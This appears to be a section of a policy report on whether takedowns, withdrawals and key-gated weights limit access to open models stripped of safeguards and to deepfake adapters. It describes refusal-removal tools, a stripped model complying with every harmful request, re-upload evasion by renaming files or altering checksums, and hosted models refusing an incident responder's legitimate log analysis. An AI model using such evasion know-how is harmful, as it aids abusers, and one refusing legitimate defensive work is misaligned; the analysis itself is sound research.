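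"Offensive security" is also the name of a legitimate trade, in which companies hire specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses. Hugging Face staff may have left some uploads up because they judged them to be for that work, or because they had not reached them. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated the models differently. Stokel-Walker does not report whether Z.ai, another user or the hub's own staff prompted the removal, so it can't be counted as a takedown that a developer obtained.

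This leaves developers with little guidance. Z.ai would have learned from even a few lines of published explanation whether to complain about a model's title, its tested abilities or its uploader's intentions.

### What Nvidia's purchase changes

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised that the hub would remain open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation but not moderation or takedowns. The hub's content policy was still dated April 2025 when ConductAtlas last captured it on 21 October, so the October removal doesn't seem to reflect a new written rule.

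Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data there. The deal means that Nvidia, as owner, could use the hub's existing terms to order the removal of a dangerous derivative of one of its own Nemotron models, without needing an outside company's agreement. Nvidia would find it harder than Z.ai or OpenAI to say that the decision was someone else's.

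Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would mean that other developers bring their takedown requests to a company that publishes rival models. If Alibaba asked for the removal of a Qwen model stripped of its safeguards, refusing could embarrass Alibaba, while agreeing too readily could look like an attempt to remove derivatives of a rival's model. Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run models, so it gains when more models are in use. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push to dominate the wider AI ecosystem.

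None of this shows that moderation will get worse. Nvidia has far more money to spend on it than Hugging Face had, and more to lose from a scandal. But the conflict of interest is a good reason for the hub to explain its removals and refusals publicly, at least when the model belongs to a competitor.

### The dispute over hosting

More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. People who defend hosting them point out that a model's lack of refusals is not itself an attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says it turns a model into "an answering machine" and that most demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann is well placed to hear from users but has a stake in the answer, and no published count of users' purposes supports or refutes the claim about demand.

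Hugging Face itself provided the defenders' best example. After attackers using AI agents broke into its systems in 2026, its staff tried to analyse the logs with leading hosted models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an incident responder from an attacker (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

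This is strong evidence for open weights but weaker evidence for hosting stripped derivatives, because the disclosure identifies the model as Z.ai's own release. If that release did the work without refusing, defenders of hosting stripped derivatives still need examples of work that requires one. Such examples probably exist, since Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about these models but accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

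Woodward nonetheless calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but Woodward sees a difference between that and offering finished copies to everyone. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, argues that open-weight models are now almost as good as the leading closed ones, so advanced abilities reach people whatever their intentions. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, which is a reason to treat Kurtz's alarm with some care. But Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, found in tests that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of harmful requests, a version without its safeguards complied with every one.

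Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further, arguing that the possible benefits of stripped models don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). For image models, objectors can cite a finding by AI Forensics, a European watchdog, that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Researchers can study refusals without a public tool that does this.

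The two sides disagree mainly about how many harmful users would lack the skill or patience to strip a model's safeguards themselves, and how many legitimate users would lose something they need. Removing ready-made copies would do little to stop a skilled attacker, but would do more to hinder a teenager or a small-time fraudster if they could not easily find another copy. The case for removal may also depend on the type of model, because it is much easier to name a legitimate use for a language model without safeguards, such as security research, than for an adapter that generates nude images of a particular actress.

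Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the technique behind abliteration, feels "a bit torn". In 2024 he and colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. He now wants researchers to look for a middle way that lets people customise a model without removing almost all of its restrictions. Hubs could also take a middle way on access. The uploader of the stripped GLM-5.3 that stayed up had already set conditions on downloading it. If Hugging Face set the conditions instead, and checked that applicants did security work, it could keep such models available to defenders without offering them to every visitor.

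## Whether takedowns reduce access to harmful models

The third premise behind post-release commitments is that some action reduces the harm. When someone other than the developer uploads a derivative model, the obvious action is a takedown, though whether it works depends on what counts as success. Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 in October 2026, but Stokel-Walker found the same uploader's other version still on the site, and people could have used that instead.

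There are four possible measures:

1. The file is gone from the hub.
2. The model is harder to find.
3. Fewer people use it.
4. Less harm results.

How successful a takedown looks depends on the measure used. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people a month download a stripped model, and 20 of them intend fraud. The hub deletes the model, and the following month 700 people find another copy while 300 give up. If the hub checks only whether the page still loads, the takedown looks like a complete success, but use has actually fallen by 30%. The fraudsters also try harder than the hobbyists, and 18 of the 20 find another copy, so the number of active fraudsters has fallen by only 10%.

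Most of the published evidence concerns the first two measures.

### How stripped language models spread

In September 2026, 10a Labs published *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study of who makes, copies and builds on stripped language models. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest a stripped model and 12 that do so only in context, including some in Chinese and Japanese. They also collected everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories, dated from January 2024 to early March 2026.

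GPT-5 then classified 3,471 of the candidates as original stripped models, 8,164 as compressed copies, 547 as merges and 178 as malicious datasets. It rejected the remaining 30% as false matches. Two earlier studies that 10a Labs cites used other methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models, so the overall scale is probably right.

The people who strip models are mostly not the people who copy them. The study found at least 1,055 producers, of whom 61% had published a single stripped model and only 24% also redistributed. Copying is much more concentrated. Of at least 1,011 redistributors, three accounts (mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov) made 52% of the compressed copies.

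The researchers ran a similar search on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use a language model stripped of its safeguards, recommend one or select one by default. They classed 411 of these, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of all applications, and cybersecurity tools 16%.

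The 1,643 applications are called malicious because of what they are designed to do, whether or not anyone has used them to commit a crime. They had about 11,600 GitHub stars (which work like bookmarks), an average of about seven each, so many may have had few users.

The study has other limits. GPT-5 made its decisions in a single pass, and nobody checked them against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. The study counted Hugging Face repositories, and the same weights can appear in several. The search did not cover ModelScope, private repositories or direct downloads, so it probably missed many copies. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the study would have missed some applications, particularly those described in Chinese or Japanese.

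The largest gap in 10a Labs' evidence on takedowns is that it counted files and projects, not the people who used them, and did not track any model before and after a removal. It inferred from the number of copies that stripped models persist "regardless of upstream removal." That may well be correct, but it only addresses whether the models remain available.

### The arithmetic of copies

The reasoning behind it is simple. Suppose a hub removes each copy of a model with probability 0.9, and what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others. The hub then removes all n copies with probability 0.9ⁿ, and at least one survives with probability

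1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a hub removes each copy of a model with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three copies stays up is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten copies, the chance is 65%. To get the ten-copy figure down to 5%, the hub would have to remove each copy with a probability of about 99.5%.

Both cases are realistic. On average, an original in the 10a Labs data has 2.4 compressed copies, which makes three or four files in all. But other accounts turned the 192 originals published by one producer, huihui-ai, into roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, so a typical huihui-ai model exists in about ten files. The average for all other producers is about 1.9 copies. At the high end, a model that Venice.ai commissioned from the maker of the Dolphin models had 73 copies on Hugging Face, and by the same formula at least one would almost certainly survive.

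The weak point is the assumption that removals are independent. If a hub's staff decide that a model breaks the rules and then look for every copy, they will tend to remove the copies together. In the extreme case, the hub removes all of them or none. With the same 0.9 probability of removal, the model survives 10% of the time, whether it has three copies or a hundred.

A hub can only act on copies of a model if it can recognise them. Social media companies find repeat uploads of an abusive picture with perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that still match after small changes to the image. Mai and colleagues found no equivalent for models made to produce intimate images of a particular victim. Checksums miss compressed copies, so staff would have to rely on what uploaders declare about a model's origin, or on slower tests that compare models' weights and answers.

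The independence assumption can also fail in other ways that make survival more likely. If nine of the ten copies are on Hugging Face and the tenth is on a site that never removes models, the model survives even if Hugging Face removes all nine. News of a coming removal can also prompt people to make more copies.

The formula also gives the same result when one copy survives as when none has been removed. Suppose a stripped model once appeared near the top of the search results and now exists only on an obscure page without a description. Somebody who knows where to look can still get it, but most casual users won't know, so the loss of the easy copies may matter more for them than the survival of the last one.

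### Few redistributors and one popular registry

The same data can therefore support a more hopeful view of takedowns. If three accounts make half the copies, a hub could prevent much of the copying by removing only those three. The average in the 10a Labs data would fall from 2.4 copies per original to 1.1 if nobody took their place.

Targeting producers looks much less promising. In November 2025 Heretic, a tool by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. Producers made about 89 original stripped models a month before it appeared and about 338 a month in the following four and a half months. A hub that deleted originals one at a time would have to delete them nearly four times as fast to achieve the same result, and most of the producers would have uploaded only one.

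Redistributors would be harder to replace than producers because the largest run something like a service. Mradermacher, for example, has a partly automated process and a public request system with around 3,000 discussions. But none of this is secret or very difficult, and about a thousand other accounts already do some of it.

A hub would also have to decide whether to close an account or only delete its stripped models. 10a Labs reports that stripped models made up 80% of mradermacher's output but only 6% of RichardErkhov's. It also puts RichardErkhov's total at more than 26,000 models, and the 364 stripped copies would be about 1.4% of that, which doesn't match the 6%. By either figure, closing RichardErkhov's account would mainly delete ordinary models.

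The case for acting at a few distribution points is stronger for applications. Ollama's registry lets users download a model with one command. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. In total, 499 applications, or 30%, used models from the Dolphin family. 10a Labs attributes the family's lead mainly to its place in Ollama's registry.

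The timing fits this explanation. Developers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, as Ollama's distribution improved and months before Heretic increased the supply of stripped models. If developers built more applications because access became easier, making access harder might slow that growth.

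The evidence for this is only correlational, though. All kinds of software built on language models multiplied over the same period, and the study has no comparison group of applications built on ordinary models. An application that mentions Ollama also may not get its model from Ollama's registry, because Ollama can run model files from other sources.

Removing Dolphin from the registry would break the installation instructions of some of these applications for new users. People who had already installed them would be unaffected, and a developer still maintaining one could switch to another stripped model by editing a line or two. For example, one GitHub user offered a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both built on a version of Dolphin. The malicious parts were the prompts and the surrounding code, which would work with other models too. GitHub could do more about those two tools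 than a model hub could, by removing them.

### After Triangle104's models disappeared

In 2026, some time after the researchers finished collecting data in March, Triangle104's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face, which created an accidental test of these ideas. The account had published 936 of the compressed copies, or 11% of the total, and had favoured models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored".

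10a Labs doesn't explain whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner did, or why. It treats the episode as an example of persistence and says the 936 copies survive elsewhere as further copies, but doesn't say how many of them do. It also doesn't report whether downloads changed or whether the applications that depended on the copies were affected. The outcome is therefore known only on the first of the four measures, and only for one hub.

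Popular models very likely remain available after a takedown. Mradermacher and another redistributor, bartowski, had also repackaged the model that Venice.ai commissioned, so people still had plenty of other copies after Triangle104's was lost. It is more doubtful that less popular models remain as accessible. If Triangle104 had made the only compressed copy of an obscure merge, the original might still be online, but a person with an ordinary laptop would have to compress it first or ask another redistributor to do it.

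A proper test would not be difficult. Someone with the list of 936 repositories could check how many of the original models had another compressed copy, compare downloads of those copies in the months before and after the removal, and try to install the applications that named Triangle104's files. Hugging Face has the download records to do most of this. If monthly downloads of the remaining copies rose by as many as Triangle104's copies had been getting, users had switched to the remaining copies. If they rose by half as many, the removal had probably reduced downloads, at least on Hugging Face.

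### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai carried out a much larger removal in 2025, when it banned models that imitate real people. Most were adapters trained to produce one person's face and body. A user could combine such an adapter with one trained to depict a sexual act and make pornography of a film star or a former classmate.

Shortly before the ban, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used Civitai's own data to count the models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". It found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The tag also covered people who weren't celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a similar number using a different label. In January 2025, 33,804 adapters carried Civitai's "person of interest"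 label, or 15% of all adapters on the site.

Not all of these models were for sexual images, and the researchers did not generate any images to check how many were. Only 14.5% of the models in the Oxford count had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude", but Civitai's rules forbade explicit images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. In a smaller set that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% of 2,083 deepfake models depicted women.

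Two of the Oxford findings support opposite conclusions about the value of removal. According to tutorials, anyone with a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could train an adapter in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. An abuser with those means can quickly replace a deleted adapter. But only 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 models, which averaged about 430 downloads each. Far more people downloaded ready-made adapters than shared their own, and many of the downloaders would presumably not have bothered if they had needed to collect photographs and train an adapter themselves.

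Payment companies forced the change. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first tried a milder step, stopping creators from earning money on content showing real people and making that content harder to find. The payment company was not satisfied, and Civitai had to suspend card payments from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced that the company was removing every model and image based on a real person, however innocent. The company called this a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners" and also cited the new US Take It Down Act.

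Civitai did not mention any request from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which developed the image models that most of these adapters modify. Card payment processors therefore brought about the largest takedown of harmful derivatives recorded in this report. They had made no promises about AI safety, but they could stop Civitai's income within days.

The ban did inconvenience people who made abusive images. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, followed a Telegram channel where a prolific maker wrote that "the removal of those models really affect me". Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than users expected, and a member of a group trying to save them complained that many thousands could not be backed up. This evidence comes from two people's remarks in the first days after the announcement. Maiberg expected the disruption to be short because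 the uploaders still had their files.

### Re-uploads on Hugging Face

By July 2025 the archiving group had hundreds of members and a program for moving Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Seven months earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 deepfake models on the site, but they had searched only two model families and excluded rarely downloaded files.

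The re-uploads don't clearly show that takedowns fail, though they are often taken as proof. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and about a tenth of them turned up on Hugging Face. Some of the rest were surely on other sites or in private collections, but a large share of the files were no longer where a newcomer would look.

A tenth of the files could still account for much more than a tenth of the use. The hundred most popular models in the Oxford data were 0.3% of the total but received nearly 10% of the downloads, and archivists had good reason to save popular models first.

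The re-uploads were also harder to find. They had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not bring them up. People had to know about a separate website that the archivists had built, which someone outside the group might never hear of. There they could enter a model's old name, old Civitai address or checksum and get a link to the new copy.

The archivists' website also made it easy for Hugging Face to act. Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their checksums, which 404 Media used to find the copies. Hugging Face could have checked the files on its own servers against those checksums and found every unaltered copy, whatever its name. Uploaders could avoid detection by changing a single byte of a file, but they would then have to update their lookup site for each altered file. 404 Media asked Hugging Face how it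 planned to moderate these models and received no answer.

Checksums cannot catch a new adapter of someone nobody has depicted before. Mai and colleagues describe research that could help a hub screen uploads without producing illegal pictures. In one method, the hub feeds random noise through an image model with the adapter attached and classifies the adapter from the model's internal signals. This can reveal that an adapter specialises in child abuse material. Recognising that an adapter depicts a particular woman is harder, though there is some evidence that researchers can partly reconstruct a face from an adapter's weights.

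Many Civitai users had moved to Tensor.Art, which also restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities in July 2025, again under pressure from payment processors. Tensor.Art called the restriction temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that creators were running out of easy places to host their work. This is a better result than Civitai's ban could have achieved alone, because each additional site that restricts these models makes it harder for creators to move again.

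Hugging Face still hosted some harmful models after others had gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* followed up in June 2026 on the uploaders whose models journalists had reported a year earlier. Most of their accounts still existed, but some or all of their content had gone, including a model that imitated a teenage-looking actress. Another user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of women in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The adapters' filenames included the name of a model that people use mainly for pornography, so Hugging Face's staff could have found them with a text search.

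Most of the files taken down stayed down, but the supply of such models continued, as one would expect when a hub acts on lists from journalists. Civitai's record on a narrower category suggests that a more active policy can achieve more. Civitai blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to produce photorealistic depictions of minors. They searched names and descriptions, so they could have missed a well-disguised model.

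### The July 2026 study of Hugging Face

In late July 2026 newspapers and politicians took up the subject again. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) summarised the news in Engadget as a finding that "the majority of its models" would make such images. In France, the High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police unit that handles reports of illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a senator's letter asking what Hugging Face would do about tools that people had reportedly used to make sexual images of women and children.

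*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, found that seven of nine models would undress a woman. The researchers gave each model one AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request for a topless version. They chose the models behind the image-editing demos that Hugging Face's default ranking put first. Loupia calls these the most used tools, which is plausible, but the researchers did not select them by usage. Hugging Face had 2.9 million models at the time, so the results do not show how most of them would respond.

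The researchers also examined the demos, which Hugging Face calls Spaces. A Space lets anyone run a model in a web browser without installing it. The researchers used a language model to read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. They found a check on the output in 3% of these Spaces and a check on the user's request or picture in none.

In their third test, the researchers studied demand by putting up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 60% of all requests) asked to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor.

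These figures come from a few decoy Spaces over one week. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. The figure could also be too high, if people with ordinary editing jobs mostly use better-known programs and unfamiliar Spaces mainly draw people whom other services have refused. Because the decoys produced no pictures, the experiment measures what people tried to do, not how many abusive images Hugging Face's real Spaces have made. It could not by itself support the senator's stronger statement about use.

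The most important result for takedowns is that only 3.6% of the requests concerned a person the classifier recognised. Some of the other people may have been AI-generated. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the message board 4chan that had a similar result. It found that 55.8% of the targets of nudification there were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

Civitai's ban removed tens of thousands of adapters that each imitated one person, usually a celebrity. The general image editors in the AI Forensics study can make a fake nude of someone from a single photograph, so an abuser who wants to target a colleague does not have to find or train an adapter of her. Removing every celebrity adapter would not prevent this kind of abuse, and a hub could not remove the editors without also taking away a tool that people use to restore old photographs.

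Hugging Face could reduce access more effectively by acting on Spaces, because they run on machines it controls. If it required Spaces to check their output, or shut down those that didn't, the change would affect every visitor at once, much as when OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update. People could still download the underlying models, but they would need suitable hardware and some skill to run them. Those who rely on a free tool in the browser would lose access, and the decoy experiment suggests that there are many of them.

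Some people who lose access to a removed model would go elsewhere. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that websites for nudifying pictures of real people have more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and most of these visitors don't need Hugging Face. To find out whether a removal reduced harm, researchers would have to compare the amount of abuse before and after it, for instance by counting reports to schools and helplines or new images on the forums where abusers share them. None of the studies of Civitai or Hugging Face did this, so it is still only a reasonable guess that these takedowns spared anyone from abuse.

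## Withdrawing, replacing or correcting a released model

A developer has to ask a hub to remove other people's uploads, but it can change or delete its own official copy at any time. The effect on copies already in use depends on which action it takes.

| Action | What the developer does | Existing copies it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting | Takes the model out of a catalogue or menu but leaves the files available elsewhere | None |
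| Withdrawal | Deletes its official files | None, though programs that fetch the files afresh stop working |
| Marking as outdated | Leaves the files up with a warning or a link to a newer version | None directly; people who revisit the page may act on it |
| Corrected version | Publishes repaired weights | Copies whose owners install the repair, or whose software fetches the newest version automatically |
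| Ending a licence | Stops offering the old terms, or cancels the rights of someone who broke them | None physically; further use may become unlawful |
| Recall | Retrieves or disables copies | All of them in principle, but nobody can do this with ordinary weights |

Developers have limited power to withdraw a released model by ending its licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which grants rights irrevocably. OpenAI could put stricter terms on a later model, but it could not cancel the rights of people who already have gpt-oss. Meta's Llama licence lets Meta terminate the agreement with a user who breaches it, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta would first have to find that user.

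### Microsoft's WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team in China released WizardLM-2, a language model it had fine-tuned from Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, dates the release to Monday 15 April. The Information, in an excerpt on Slashdot, dates it to Tuesday, perhaps because of the time difference.

Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. On 16 April the team apologised, in a post that Android Authority reproduced, for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or hateful output. The team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. According to The Information, Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before release.

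Those few hours were long enough for the model to spread. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported the following week that several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to both sites. OctoAI kept offering it under another name. The withdrawal also drew attention to the model, because Reddit users wanted to try something they assumed was toxic. Anyone who had started building on WizardLM-2 could continue with a re-uploaded copy or a hosting company.

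OctoAI then arranged the missing check itself. Its partner Vijil ran 9,900 test prompts, and WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of them, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model it was built on. WizardLM-2 did worse in one small category, failing two of 50 adversarial prompts that both comparison models passed. OctoAI was offering the model to customers, so it had reason to hope for a good result. The scores fit Microsoft's account of a procedural mistake better than they fit a dangerous model, but terrible scores would not have made the copies any harder to get.

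### Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022, had much longer to spread. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train it, contained links to child sexual abuse material. The researchers also identified version 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway, which had released the model, left it on Hugging Face for another eight months before removing it on 29 August 2024.

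Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) presents the removal as an apparent response to such questions. The timing supports that reading, but Runway may have brought forward a removal it already intended. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model.

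In the month before the removal, Hugging Face recorded more than six million downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model stayed available on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives, and Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would act only on evidence of misuse. By 7 September, nine days after Runway deleted the model, a community account had put it back on Hugging Face. The mirror's page later showed 2.36 million downloads. Hugging Face normally displays a monthly total, so the mirror may have kept nearly two-fifths of the old traffic. Other users may have moved to a newer generator, found another mirror, or kept using a file they already had.

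People following published instructions noticed the deletion most, but an abuser who already had the file on a hard disk would not have been affected. Programs that named Runway's page got an error. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who wanted to train the model further could not open the page to accept its licence, and a reply pointed to the mirror. A month after the removal, the sample code for ByteDance's Hyper-SD still named Runway's copy. CaioXapelaum (2024) proposed a two-line fix to ByteDance in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*.

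Deleting a model can also create a security problem. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found thousands of software projects that referred to Hugging Face models whose owners had closed their accounts. A stranger could register an abandoned account name and put a malicious file where those projects expected the old model. A developer that withdraws a model can prevent this by keeping its account. It can also help users by leaving a page that explains the withdrawal and names a replacement.

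### Google's Gemma

Google went less far with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. On Friday 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter complaining that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*).

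Google said the reason for the removal was that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use Google had never intended. According to VentureBeat, it wanted to "prevent this confusion". Given the timing, Blackburn's complaint very probably triggered the removal, but Google did not present it as a response to the complaint.

Google delisted Gemma but left the weights available for download and kept the model in its API. In a second letter, which her office published on 21 November in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that the model "has not been contained" because developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. That is correct, although her figure of 200 million people is probably a count of downloads. She also told Google to shut its models down until it could control them,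 but Google could shut down only its hosted services.

Developers who ran Gemma themselves or used the API could carry on as before. Those who had built projects in AI Studio may have lost their work, as Google did not tell VentureBeat whether it had saved it. VentureBeat advised developers to save projects before a company removes the model they depend on, and noted that people without a local copy of software can easily lose access to it. Withdrawals therefore give honest users a reason to keep their own copies, which makes later withdrawals less effective.

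### Who installs a corrected version

Blackburn pointed out that Gemini, Google's hosted flagship, did not invent accusations when asked the same question. One question is weak evidence that Google knew how to fix Gemma. Even if it did and published a repaired version, the applications built on Gemma would improve only if their developers chose to install it, as Tse and colleagues observe of open-weight updates in general.

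Many builders would want this repair, since a company whose customer-service chatbot invents crimes could lose customers or face a lawsuit. Someone who uses an image model to make abusive pictures would not want a version that can no longer make them. Corrections are therefore most useful for faults that hurt the person running the model and least useful for abilities that person wants. If a developer publicly warns that version 1.0 has weak safeguards, abusers also learn which version to keep.

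Even users with no bad intentions may stay with the old version. While Hugging Face still hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5, it encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, which suppresses inappropriate images. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train version 1.5, said it had trained its own later models on filtered data. Version 1.5 nevertheless remained the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. It had millions of downloads, and most were probably not for abuse.

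Good security practice also slows corrections down. A program that fetches a model by name alone loads the newest version, so it can pick up a repair automatically, but also a malicious replacement or an unexpected change in behaviour. Unit 42 therefore advises builders to tie their programs to one exact version and, for sensitive work, to keep a checked copy in their own storage. The developer's repair then doesn't reach those programs until someone changes the version by hand. A hospital would also need to repeat its tests before switching.

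Derivatives add delay. Repairing a base model does not change the fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies others have already made from it. The maker of each copy has to redo the work, and some will have lost interest. As an invented example, suppose a repair must pass through a fine-tuner, a redistributor and an application builder, and each has a 60% chance of acting within three months. If those chances are independent, the repair reaches 0.6³, or about 22%, of applications in that time.

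Many people who build on a model will not hear about a fix, since the developer usually has no list of users. An access form gives the developer contact details for some of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests letting only verified researchers download the weights of the most capable models, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. The developer would then know whom to warn, but it would no longer be releasing the weights to everyone.

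### Weights that need a key

Some researchers want to publish models that work only with the owner's permission. If the owner could later refuse permission, that would be close to a recall.

The simplest method is to encrypt the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format that encrypts each table of weights with a separate key, which a key service releases to users who meet the owner's conditions. Someone who copies the file without the keys cannot run the model. But the format is meant for companies distributing closed models to customers. It decrypts the weights on the customer's machine, so a customer who controls that machine might be able to save them and pass them on.

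Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose requiring permission for every use:

1. The user's software computes a short code from the request and sends the code to the model's owner.
2. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key to turn the code into a token that is valid only for that request.
3. The model runs on the user's computer with the request and the token. With a valid token it answers almost exactly as the original model would, and without one it answers badly.

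The owner could disable the model everywhere by issuing no more tokens. But users hold the whole file, so if the token check is a separate step in the program, they can find it and delete it. The owner therefore has to build the check into the model's calculations.

Cheng and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. Scrambling the program barely slows it, but a determined expert may unscramble it. Secure hardware keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of a chip. OpenAI proposed something similar in May 2024 to protect its own weights from theft, in which a GPU's identity would be verified before it received the weights. For a public release, every user would need an approved chip and have to trust its manufacturer. Cheng and colleagues thought this practical for small models on ordinary processors, but not yet for models with billions of parameters.

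Fully homomorphic encryption gives the strongest protection. It lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the owner can decrypt the answer. Cheng and colleagues report that it often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as normal, so an answer that now takes five seconds would take between 83 minutes and nearly six days.

They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Such answers are training material for a copy that needs no permission. In a simplified setting, the number that suffices is proportional to

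(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the attacker will accept and δ is the chance of failure. By this formula, halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many answers. The owner has to keep users below the limit, which would be awkward for a popular chatbot.

OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues built, detects unauthorised use instead of preventing it. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then ask the model its secret fingerprint questions, and a company that answers without having reported the use loses its deposit. If a company hides 10% of its queries, inspectors who ask 20 secret questions will catch it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A model with about 7 billion parameters could hold around 1,000 of these questions with little loss of accuracy. The scheme does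 not cover a fraudster who runs the model at home, without a licence or inspections.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a method that uses some of a model's most important weights as a key. Outsiders get a version that works poorly, while authorised users can restore its full accuracy, including after updates. The paper leaves key revocation to future work, so the owner cannot cut off someone who already has the key. Tse and colleagues find cryptographic and hardware methods promising but note that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

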